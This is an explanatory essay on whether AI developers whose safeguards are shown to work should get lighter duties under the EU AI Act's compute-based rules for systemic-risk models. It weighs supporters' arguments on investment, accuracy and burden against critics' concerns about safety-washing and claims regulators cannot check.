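# Should Proven AI Safeguards Earn Lighter Regulation? The Incentive Argument and Its Critics

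## What triggers AI obligations, and what credit for safeguards would change

Credit for safeguards is any reduction in legal duties, liability or penalties that an AI developer earns by showing that its safeguards work. A safeguard is a technical measure or process meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. The idea is a response to the first laws on powerful AI models, which tied the heaviest duties to the amount of computation that went into a model. Under those laws, a developer that protects its model well has the same duties as one that protects it badly. Supporters expect credit to increase investment in safeguards and spare careful firms needless work, while critics expect some developers to earn credit for safeguards that look better than they are.

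The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the clearest case of a law built this way.

### How a training-compute threshold works

Developers train an AI model by passing large amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need some 53,000 of those chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of that size would cost about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

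The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A smaller group of models falls into the class "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" because they have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

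The extra duties follow from that classification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision, lists four:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks.
3. Report serious incidents without undue delay.
4. Keep the model and the physical infrastructure behind it secure.

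In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and it expects providers to assess and mitigate risk from then until the lifecycle ends.

The provider can rebut the presumption, but its evidence must concern the model's capabilities, such as benchmark scores, forecasts from smaller versions of the model or details of its architecture. The provider carries the burden of proof and must still meet every obligation while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for leaving the class, a position that a later section examines. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters,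 the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute.

Legislators had a practical reason to count computation, since a developer must reserve chips and plan the run months ahead and so knows the figure before training starts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it must estimate its compute before the large run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Developers can't measure benchmark scores until a model is trained, or count its users until it is released. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, and that cutting it usually makes the model worse, so a developer gains little by gaming the figure. They also note that cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design, and that it rises with cost, which keeps most small firms out of scope. EU law uses a similar first filter in the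 Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, whatever those platforms do to keep their users safe.

### What the count leaves out

Compute is only indirectly related to harm. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error on the prediction task it trains on), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that regulators should use the compute threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then choose the required protections based on better evidence. They would allow some precautionary protections based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

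*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of trigger. Compute is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of risk. Capability tests are a better indicator but take more effort. A threshold based on risk itself would be ideal, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. Credit for safeguards would push the law towards risk thresholds, since a safeguard matters only through its effect on risk.

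A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that their compute has doubled about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted roughly 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the load on local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Act still set it at 10^25 FLOP in July 2026. Raising the threshold would free many developers from the extra duties regardless of how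 careful they are, so it is a different reform from giving credit for safeguards.

A developer can also keep a powerful model under the training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that computation at inference, when the finished model answers requests, can replace some training compute. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Still, the argument weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that cutting training compute means giving up capability.

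Training compute does not measure safeguards. A developer that spends a year building a system to detect misuse adds almost nothing to its FLOP total. A model has the same training compute whether it is behind strict access controls or free for anyone to download.

### Safeguards and the risk that remains

The main kinds of safeguard protect against different failures:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests.
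- Filters are separate programs that screen what users send in and what the model sends back, and block dangerous material.
- Misuse monitoring looks for patterns of abuse across accounts, so that staff can investigate and suspend users.
- Access controls limit who can use a model or its riskiest functions.
- Weight security keeps thieves from copying the model's parameters, also called its weights. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or access controls.
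- Internal processes cover testing before release, rules for halting a launch and plans for responding to incidents.

Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse, above all in cybercrime. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, which describes the case, also notes that systemic risk depends partly on how a developer releases a model and whether others can remove its safeguards. Regulators already ask about safeguards. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement arm for general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the subjects included security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

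Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and safeguards can lower either. A simplified calculation shows how the pieces fit. Let H be the harm to expect from a model in a year with no safeguards, and let e be the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent. Then

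residual risk = H × (1 − e).

Suppose an unprotected model would enable 20 serious cyberattacks a year. Safeguards that stop 90% of them leave 2, and safeguards that stop half leave 10. A more capable model that would enable 100 attacks without safeguards would still enable 10 with the 90% safeguards, as many as the weaker model with the poorer ones. A developer can therefore have excellent safeguards and a high residual risk, so a scheme that rewards the quality of safeguards can treat that developer differently from one that rewards low residual risk. In practice, neither the number of attacks an unprotected model would enable nor the share that safeguards stop is a known constant, and that share tends to fall as attackers learn to get around the safeguards.

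The Act does use the term, but in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must reduce residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework defines "acceptable" in measurable terms. Koessler and colleagues cite two examples from other industries: the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the UK nuclear regulator's view that a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Credit based on residual risk would need a similar number for AI. Lawmakers could avoid setting one by rewarding developers for installing listed safeguards, but then a developer would earn credit for having a filter whether or not it worked.

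### Four forms that credit could take

The most generous form of credit would exempt a well-protected model from designation, leaving its provider with only the basic duties of documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. But the threshold applies before training, when most safeguards exist only as plans, so a regulator would have to accept promises or wait to grant the exemption until it had tested the finished model.

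A milder version keeps the designation and lightens the duties. The provider might file shorter reports, repeat its evaluations less often or skip an outside audit, while still reporting serious incidents and answering the regulator's questions. Another part of the Act now allows something comparable. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission may limit certain duties for AI safety components in regulated products where sector-specific law already protects people equally well, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. That relief depends on the other law, so a firm cannot earn it by building better safeguards.

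Credit could also protect the developer in court while leaving every regulatory duty in place. For instance, a rule could make it harder for an injured person to win damages from a company that met a recognised safety standard. Lawyers call this kind of conditional protection a safe harbour.

The law could also reduce the penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, 3% is €60 million. A weak version of this credit already exists. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out ways to meet their obligations, and *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists "potentially lower fines" among the benefits of signing. *Brussels Gains New AI Act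 Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not. The credit rewards a commitment to a set of practices, which is easier to check than proof that the practices prevent harm.

Each of these rewards needs a rule for how much a developer gets. Under pass/fail credit, a developer that meets a fixed standard receives the whole reward, and others receive nothing. If the standard were to block 95% of test attacks, a developer at 94% would get nothing and a developer at 96% would have no further reason to improve. Graded credit rewards each improvement, but the regulator must be able to tell 80% from 85% with enough confidence to defend the difference in a dispute. Escape from designation is pass/fail because a model is either in the class or out of it, while fines can vary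 in amount and so suit graded credit. Lawmakers could lighten duties either way, removing them all at one standard or one at a time as the evidence improves.

### Two developers above the threshold

Two hypothetical companies, Castell and Reedham, have each trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the models are about equally capable. Castell has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, added filters, hired a team to investigate suspicious accounts and given only a few engineers access to the weights. Reedham relies on refusal training that users get around by rephrasing a question. It logs how customers use the model but nobody reads the logs, and most of its technical staff could copy the weights.

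Both companies owe the four extra duties, but Castell can count its existing work towards the duty to mitigate, while Reedham may well be in breach of that duty and could face a fine. Once a developer has done enough to comply, however, it gains nothing under the Act by doing more. Castell must also prepare the same kinds of evaluation and report as Reedham, no matter how little risk its safeguards leave.

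Suppose the EU offered credit for safeguards. Reedham could earn it by doing what Castell did, which would take money and staff and make its service somewhat less convenient for customers. It could also spend less, tune its model to the attacks the assessor is known to use, and submit a well-written account of monitoring that barely happens. If that worked, Reedham would escape some of the duties that might have exposed its weak safeguards, and the public would be worse off than if the EU offered no credit.

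## The case for credit: investment, accuracy and lighter burdens

Supporters of credit expect most developers in Reedham's position to respond by copying Castell. They have usually argued for something milder than release from the AI Act's duties, such as protection from lawsuits, but much of their reasoning applies to duties too. They argue that credit would draw money into safeguards, concentrate regulation on the models most likely to cause harm and spare careful firms wasted effort. They add that voluntary certification would show customers and regulators which firms are careful.

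Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, gives the fullest account in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes that a government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers would join by choice, and those that passed would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. He describes governance as often working through incentives instead of bans, and he counts benefits such as legal protection as incentives, alongside fines. *Approach*, by the American non-profit Fathom, sets out a similar scheme in which private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) check AI products against goals a government has set. Fathom says it takes no money from companies, including AI developers. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

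### Making better safeguards pay

The investment argument has four steps:

1. A developer above the training-compute threshold owes the same duties however good its safeguards are.
2. Once it has done enough to comply, then, a better safeguard saves it no regulatory cost.
3. Left to themselves, developers spend less on safeguards than the public would want, because much of the harm from misuse falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.
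4. If duties shrank as safeguards improved, developers would spend more.

The first step is accurate for EU law, where a provider can contest the presumption only on its model's capabilities. The second follows from it, and a little algebra makes the point exact. Let s be what a firm spends on safeguards beyond the level that compliance requires, and let B(s) be everything that spending brings back to the firm, such as customers' trust and fewer scandals. Let R be the cost of the extra duties. Under the threshold, the firm's gain from safeguards is

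B(s) − s − R.

Because R is the same whatever s is, it has no effect on the choice of s. The firm stops spending when another euro on safeguards would bring back less than a euro, and it stops at the same place whether its duties are cheap or ruinous, so long as it still releases the model. With credit, R falls as s rises, and the gain becomes

B(s) − s − R(s).

Each extra euro now also saves something in duties, so the firm spends past the point where it would otherwise have stopped.

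For the third step, Ball gives the example of criminals who use an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law punished only the criminals, police would have to pursue every case, while the developer would have little or no duty to prevent the next one. He concludes that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the cost of such harm. Fathom similarly says the industry as a whole is "not sufficiently incentivized to fully align its interests with those of the public".

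Ball also lists the work he wants a system of governance to "incentivize and accelerate". Developers would check training data for security weaknesses, research ways to keep models under control, harden them against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and monitor use for illicit requests. They would also give governments access for testing before release and publish information about their models, which helps outsiders judge a model but doesn't itself stop an attack. Ball notes that most of this work takes research and a share of a limited computing budget. Chips used for monitoring can't also serve customers or train the next model, so safeguards cost a developer more than a safety team's salaries.

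Microsoft has argued that a training-compute threshold can penalise safety work. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, which ran until May 2025, officials proposed adding the compute that a second company uses to modify a model to the compute that went into the original. If the total passed 10^25 FLOP, the second company would have to assess and mitigate systemic risk from scratch. A firm that took a model trained with 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and spent 3 × 10^23 FLOP teaching it to refuse dangerous requests would reach 1.01 × 10^25 and acquire the full set of duties because it made the model safer. Microsoft's *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that firms might skip minor safety modifications to stay under the threshold. The paper is unsigned, but the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur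 Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists it among the papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the federal government. The problem is real, but it affects only models just short of the threshold and only safeguards that use a lot of training compute. Most monitoring, filtering and security work uses almost none. Regulators could also fix the problem without a credit scheme by leaving safety training out of the count.

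The investment argument depends on the fourth step, which is a factual premise. The saving must be large enough to change a developer's budget, and the developer must not already have planned the same spending for commercial reasons. Ball gives no figures for either, but he accepts that the size of the reward matters, and he expects some companies would decline to take part if lawmakers weakened the legal protection he proposes. The form of the reward matters too. His protection is pass/fail, so a certified developer has no further legal reason to improve until its certifier raises the standard.

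### Putting duties where the risk is

The argument from accuracy starts from the regulator's limited staff. Suppose that Castell's safeguards leave an expected two serious attacks a year and Reedham's leave ten. The regulator can examine only one of the firms closely, and a close examination leads a firm to fix the weaknesses behind a fifth of its remaining attacks. Examining Castell would prevent 0.4 attacks a year, and examining Reedham would prevent 2. Their models used the same training compute, so the threshold gives the regulator no reason to choose Reedham, but duties based on residual risk would.

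This conclusion assumes that scrutiny prevents more harm where more harm remains, and that regulators can tell, at least roughly, where the most risk remains. The first assumption is plausible, although a careless firm might also be slower to act on what examiners find. If Reedham fixed the weaknesses behind only a twenty-fifth of its attacks, examining it would do no more good than examining Castell.

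The investment and accuracy arguments call for different rewards, because a very dangerous model can still pose a high risk even with excellent safeguards. Credit meant to encourage effort would reward that model's developer, while credit meant to match duties to risk would leave all of the developer's duties in place. Supporters who make both arguments must choose between these designs or combine them, for instance by rewarding developers for the share of harm they prevent but giving no relief to anyone whose remaining risk exceeds a set level.

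Ball mostly criticizes existing thresholds for misclassifying models. Many were written before developers discovered that further training could greatly improve a finished language model's reasoning, and they would have missed the resulting models, which were, in his words, "plainly at the frontier". Developers also update their models almost weekly, so a model that a regulator classified in January may behave differently by June. Ball therefore wants governments to regulate the company, including its research practices, internal use of AI and security. Safeguards such as monitoring and weight security belong to the company more than to any single model, so his proposal suits credit better than the AI Act's approach of classifying models one at a time.

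The second half of the accuracy argument is that credit gives developers a reason to tell regulators more than uniform duties require, such as how often attackers got past their filters in testing, how quickly staff suspended abusive accounts, and how many employees can copy the weights. The AI Act already requires evaluations and documentation, and the AI Office can request more, so in the EU the gain would mainly be more detailed and candid submissions.

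Candour is harder to get. Ball expects firms to hold back commercially sensitive information if they fear an aggressive regulator will use it against them, and thinks they would be franker with a neutral private body. He notes that an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, already arranges some information-sharing among developers, and argues that such an intermediary would let firms share safety research without risking an antitrust investigation. These arguments support putting a trusted body between developers and government, but such a body could exist without credit. Credit also gives developers a motive to present their safeguards at their best, because they stand to gain from good results.

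The accuracy argument depends on someone being able to estimate residual risk well enough to beat a simple count of computation. In the consultation, Commission officials called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities but the best available measure for legal certainty. They considered benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, too immature to decide which models count as general-purpose. Microsoft prefers direct tests of capability but asked only for an optional alternative to the compute count. It concedes that capability tests offer too little legal certainty to rely on fully today, because developers soon reach the top scores, new tests keep replacing old ones and nobody has settled on a standard method. Safeguards are probably harder to measure than capabilities, since their performance depends on attackers who adapt. Koessler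 and colleagues similarly consider risk estimates too unreliable to decide matters alone. Even without precise estimates, credit would be an improvement if regulators could sort firms into better and worse protected with fewer serious mistakes than the compute threshold produces.

Accurate duties would also be heavy for developers that publish their models' weights. Ball accepts that these developers often cannot monitor use and that anyone holding the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently at little cost. Under a scheme that measured residual risk, open developers would seldom earn relief. He suggests that open models could have their own standards, since the practical ways of governing them differ from those for closed models. Separately, he judges that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweigh the added risk for now. Lightening open developers' duties for that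 reason would mean basing those duties on more than residual risk.

### Sparing careful firms

Industry groups make the argument about burden most often. In *AI Act* (2025), the computer and communications trade association CCIA Europe complained that the final Code of Practice "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Ball worries that a threshold will, over time, cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He is also sceptical of rules that add procedures, and so raise costs, without defining what a responsible company should do.

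The strongest form of the argument starts with a company like Castell, which would test its model, guard the weights and watch for misuse even if no law required it. The law still makes it document this work in prescribed ways, repeat some of it on the regulator's schedule and answer questions about it. Under the Commission's consultation paper, a provider would have to carry out its systemic risk assessment and technical mitigations separately for each distinct model, and a new version of the same model might call for another round. It could reuse its policies and internal governance. A company that releases several large models would therefore pay many of the costs several times, and if its safeguards were already good, the later rounds would uncover little.

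The burden argument assumes that the duties in question add little safety when a careful firm performs them, which is easier to believe for some duties than for others. If Castell already does what a duty requires, complying adds only the work of proving it. Otherwise, the duty may add real safety, and Castell is less careful than it looked. The argument is therefore strongest against reports, repeated tests and duplicate audits, and weak against the duty to mitigate risk itself. Incident reporting is a special case because even the best-protected firm has occasional failures that other developers can learn from, so the safety benefit may go mostly to people outside the firm that files the report.

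Castell would also have to prove that its safeguards deserve credit. A scheme that required new evidence, outside testers and a yearly audit could replace old paperwork with new. Credit lightens the load only if proving that safeguards are good is less burdensome than the duties it removes. This is most likely when the same evidence serves several purposes, for example when a single audit satisfies the regulator, reassures an insurer and answers corporate customers' questions.

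Microsoft objected to draft rules that would have required providers to update the form they must keep describing their model each time they released a new version. It argued that requiring this for every minor round of fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small amount of data, could discourage safety improvements. A firm that patched a weakness every week would have to update the form far more often than one that left the weakness alone. This objection links the burden and investment arguments, because the extra paperwork would fall on firms doing the safety work that the law is meant to encourage.

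### Separating the careful from the careless

The remaining claim concerns what a certificate would tell other people. Customers and regulators can't easily see inside an AI company, so a firm that takes safety seriously and a firm that merely says so may look alike. Suppose that a certificate brings a reward worth W, that a careful firm must spend C to pass, and that a careless firm must spend K, which is larger because it has more to build or more to hide. If

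C < W < K,

the careful firm applies and the careless one stays away. Economists call this separation. Nobody has to discover which firm is which, because the firms reveal it by what they choose.

In an invented example, a certificate brings a reward of €10 million and costs the careful firm €4 million and the careless one €15 million. Only the careful firm applies, so the certificate works as intended. If the reward fell to €3 million, neither firm would apply and outsiders would learn nothing. If it rose to €20 million, both would apply, and the certificate would no longer show which had been careful before applying. A larger reward is therefore not always better, whereas under the investment argument it generally means more spending on safeguards.

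The two arguments can be only partly reconciled. A careless firm that spends its €15 million on real safeguards has become careful and deserves the certificate. But if it can pass with a show of safeguards for €5 million, then K is only €5 million, the reward exceeds it, and the certificate misleads everyone who relies on it. The separation argument depends on the factual premise that imitation costs more than the reward and honest work costs less. Ball's scheme raises the cost of imitation somewhat, because a developer that acts recklessly or deceitfully loses its legal protection, but this deters a firm only to the extent that it expects to be caught.

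Ball and Fathom stress the commercial side of the reward. Ball expects AI developers to depend on their reputations when they sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries such as finance and health care, and suggests that a government-backed certificate may be "far more valuable to AI industry actors than a standard government fine". Fathom promises certified products a competitive advantage. If they are right, much of W would come from customers, and governments could achieve separation while waiving few duties or none, which weakens the case for strict credit.

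### Who wants credit, and in what form

None of the supporters discussed here asks for a model to be exempt from designation because it has good safeguards. Most of the Americans want protection in lawsuits, which two bills address. OpenAI has supported SB 3444 in the Illinois legislature, and Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal RISE Act in 2025. The companies and trade groups that answered the Commission's consultation mostly want a better measure of what a model can do.

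| Supporter | What would earn relief | Relief sought |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Certification by a licensed private body, with a yearly audit | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse |
| Fathom | Verification by an IVO | A rebuttable presumption of compliance, or supporting evidence in court |
| OpenAI, on SB 3444 | Published safety reports, among other conditions | Limits on liability for very large harms |
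| Senator Lummis | Published documentation about the model | Protection from some civil lawsuits |
| Microsoft | Deriving a model from one already assessed, without adding risk | No repeat of the Code's safety and security measures |

Microsoft's request comes closest to strict credit. The third draft of the Code of Practice exempted "safely derived models", such as smaller or specialised versions of an existing model, from its safety and security measures. The original had to have been through the Code's full risk process and have no unresolved safety or security flaws. The new version could not score higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capability, weaken the original's safeguards or create a new kind of systemic risk. Microsoft wanted to relax the test so that the new version had only to match or fall below the original in most relevant categories of benchmark.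 Weakening the safeguards forfeits the exemption, but a developer earns it by having already assessed the original. Making the original's safeguards better than the Code requires brings no further relief under the exemption.

Other submissions asked for different boundaries. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) called the compute threshold arbitrary and urged the Commission to look at a model's core capabilities. It argued that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as the developer of a large public system. In the notice that accompanied its submission, BSA asked for a "more flexible, risk-based approach". That phrase could cover credit for safeguards, but BSA's stated reason for sparing the email filter is that it does so little, regardless of how well it is protected.

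Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that a bipartisan draft of a federal bill, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all converging on independent verification. This falls short of support for credit, because someone who favours verification might want a government to require outside checks of every developer and offer nothing in return.

The strict form of credit, in which good safeguards exempt a developer from designation or its duties, is therefore an extension of these supporters' reasoning. This is partly because they work in the United States. Of the model thresholds that Ball cites, one was in an executive order that President Trump had revoked and another was in a California bill that the governor had vetoed, so only the EU's was in force. The main legal risk for an American developer in early 2025 was therefore lawsuits rather than designation.

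Releasing a developer from designation also goes further than giving it legal protection. The regulator can still monitor a developer that has legal protection, and a court can refuse the protection if evidence emerges that the safeguards were worthless. A developer released from designation no longer has to provide the adversarial tests and incident reports that might have produced that evidence.

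## The case against letting safeguards reduce obligations

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission refused the strictest form of credit for safeguards, release from the systemic-risk class. Opponents of credit have further objections, some of which apply to almost any such reward and others only to a badly designed one.

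### Why the Commission refused

A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may send arguments with its notification. These must show that "exceptionally" the model "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks" (*Article 52*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The usual way is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. That standard changes over time because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones available. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

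A provider might concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission says that mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are not suitable grounds for removing such a model from the systemic-risk class, because the model "still poses systemic risks which must continuously be assessed and mitigated". The provider can still count those mitigations towards its duty to mitigate risk.

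The Commission does not spell out the argument behind that sentence, but the Act's definitions suggest one. They define systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model. A filter keeps users from reaching a dangerous capability but leaves it in the weights, so the danger returns if the filter fails, an engineer switches it off or a thief copies the weights. Similarly, a patient whose blood pressure is normal because of daily tablets still needs the tablets. Residual risk stays low only while the provider keeps doing the work that reduces it, and the duties exist partly to make sure that work continues.

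This is a good argument for keeping a well-protected developer under supervision, but a weaker one for keeping every duty in full, since a doctor may see a stable patient once a year instead of once a month. The Commission wants measures "proportionate to the systemic risks" and expects providers to combine continuous work with more thorough periodic reviews. A provider with strong safeguards could reasonably ask for more time between those reviews. The Commission's refusal doesn't rule out this modest reduction for a provider that remains in the class.

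The refusal is open to legal challenge. The phrase "specific characteristics" does not obviously exclude safeguards, since refusal training changes a model's parameters and is as much a characteristic of the model as its size. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's memo, reads the provision as allowing a provider to show that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise accepts that such a model may pose no systemic risk "for other reasons", but gives no examples. If mitigations don't count, it is hard to say what those reasons would be. A provider could point to a model's small number of users, but limiting who can use a model is itself a safeguard.

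The word "exceptionally" supports the Commission's reading. Nearly every leading developer can describe its safeguards, and if a good description were enough to qualify for the exception, the class could be left empty. Still, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

Safeguards that remove a capability altogether give critics of the Commission's rule a better example than filters or monitoring do. Suppose a developer deletes papers on engineering pathogens from its training data. This is a sturdy safeguard, because someone who jailbreaks or steals the model gets less dangerous knowledge from it. The developer may cite the deletion, since the Commission invites evidence on capabilities that includes information about "data curation and processing techniques". But this would seldom be enough to lighten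 its duties, because a model that knows little about pathogens can still match the most advanced models in general capability. The developer would therefore usually owe the same duties as one that left the papers in and added a filter, even though much of the pathogen risk is gone.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the consultation draft, the Commission worked out the procedure for contesting classification mainly in the final text. Companies that answered the consultation therefore had little to respond to on this point. The Commission's guidelines page lists only the version of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the date as 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake.

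### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a product or firm as safer than its practices make it. A company can do this without any credit scheme, in an advertisement or a published safety report. It can do so without lying, by reporting the tests that went well and letting readers draw the wrong conclusion. Credit makes the consequences more serious, because a customer who believes the advertisement may buy a worse product, while a regulator who believes the same claims in an application for credit lifts duties from the developer.

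A regulator can reward only what it can observe, so developers may improve their scores at the expense of real protection. Suppose an assessor scores developers on a known set of attacks, and one developer, Reedham, has €4 million to spend. Each million spent tuning its model against those attacks adds 5 points to the score and 1 point to real protection, meaning the percentage of all attacks that Reedham stops. Each million spent on staff to read its logs adds 1 point to the score and 3 to real protection. If safeguards earned no regulatory credit, Reedham might spend everything on staff, gaining 4 points on the score and 12 of real protection. If it needed 15 more points on the score to earn credit, it could move €3 million into tuning, gaining 16 points on the score but only 6 of real protection. The score gain would be four times as large and the protection gain half as large, even if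 nobody at Reedham intended to deceive anyone. The figures are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever the score misses some of what matters and raising it is cheaper than improving protection.

Developers could also repeat a test until their safeguard passes. If a weak filter would pass a noisy test one time in five, a developer that tries five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of at least one pass to put in its application. Regulators could prevent this by making developers register each test beforehand and report every result, but that would not stop Reedham from tuning its model to the test.

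Relief that rises gradually with test performance makes small exaggerations less tempting. If developers earn €10 million of relief for blocking 95% of test attacks and nothing below that, a developer at 94% gains the full €10 million by overstating its result by one point. If relief instead rises evenly from nothing at 50% to €10 million at 100%, the same overstatement gains it €200,000, though larger exaggerations are still profitable.

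Supporters of credit can also answer that a regulator could withdraw it, and the AI Act already has such a rule for capability arguments. Once the European Commission has accepted that a model is outside the class, the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other criteria. Legislators could copy this rule for safeguards, but it would work less well because a model's architecture and size seldom change suddenly, while a jailbreak shared online can defeat a filter overnight. The rule also relies on the provider to report facts that may end its relief.

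Losing regulatory relief is a weak punishment by itself, because a developer that cheats only returns to the duties it would have had anyway and keeps whatever it saved in the meantime. If the relief is worth €3 million a year and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of catching a false claim, the penalty must exceed €30 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Providers that give the AI Office misleading information already face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. In this example, the €60 million maximum for a company with €2 billion in turnover would be enough, but the €15 million maximum for a small company would not.

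The safety-washing objection therefore applies mainly to credit that is large, is awarded pass/fail and has little consequence when lost. Some of the problem would remain under any design, because every scheme has to score something that firms could game.

### Claims that a regulator cannot check

Even with penalties in place, a regulator has to know when a claim is false. The developer knows which attacks it has tried and how many people read its logs, while the regulator sees documents and perhaps the results of a few tests. Publishing the details would not fully solve this, because a precise account of how a filter works also helps people trying to get past it.

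The AI Office's first information requests, in August 2026, suggest that regulators cannot count on compliance even with simple duties. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Some of these companies may have been within their rights, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, checking whether a company has published a summary is far easier than checking whether its monitoring team catches abuse.

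Supporters can reply that this worry applies equally to the present law. The Act already obliges providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risk, so the AI Office must judge safeguards whether or not it gives credit for them. If it can't tell good safeguards from bad ones, the duty to mitigate is close to unenforceable. This reply is strong, and critics do better to accept it and compare the consequences of a mistake. If the office overrates Reedham's monitoring while enforcing the duty, Reedham escapes a fine but still has to run adversarial tests and report incidents, which may expose the error. If the office makes the same mistake when judging an application for credit, Reedham may stop the testing and reporting that would have exposed it.

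Suppose six of ten developers are well protected, and an assessment passes 90% of well-protected developers but also wrongly passes 25% of the others. On average, it would credit 5.4 well-protected developers and one poorly protected one, so about one in six credited developers would be poorly protected. That error rate may be acceptable if credit only lets developers file shorter reports. But if it lets them stop testing their models, the harm from the poorly protected developer could outweigh the savings for the other five.

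A cautious regulator could also resolve uncertainty against the applicant, as the Commission does when a provider contests its model's capabilities. If the evidence suggests that a filter stops between 70% and 90% of attacks, the regulator would count it as 70%, and a developer that wanted more credit would have to pay for better tests. This would reward developers for better evidence as well as better safeguards.

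Which rewards this worry rules out depends on how well outsiders can measure safeguards. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that the AI Office has begun to consider what qualifications and independence evaluators need. If regulators could do no better than guess, they should refuse every reward that depends on how well a safeguard performs. They could still reward steps that an inspector can see, such as cutting the number of people able to copy a model's weights. If regulators can roughly sort developers by how well their safeguards work, the worry still rules out letting developers escape designation but allows milder forms of credit.

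### Certifiers and governments that ask for less

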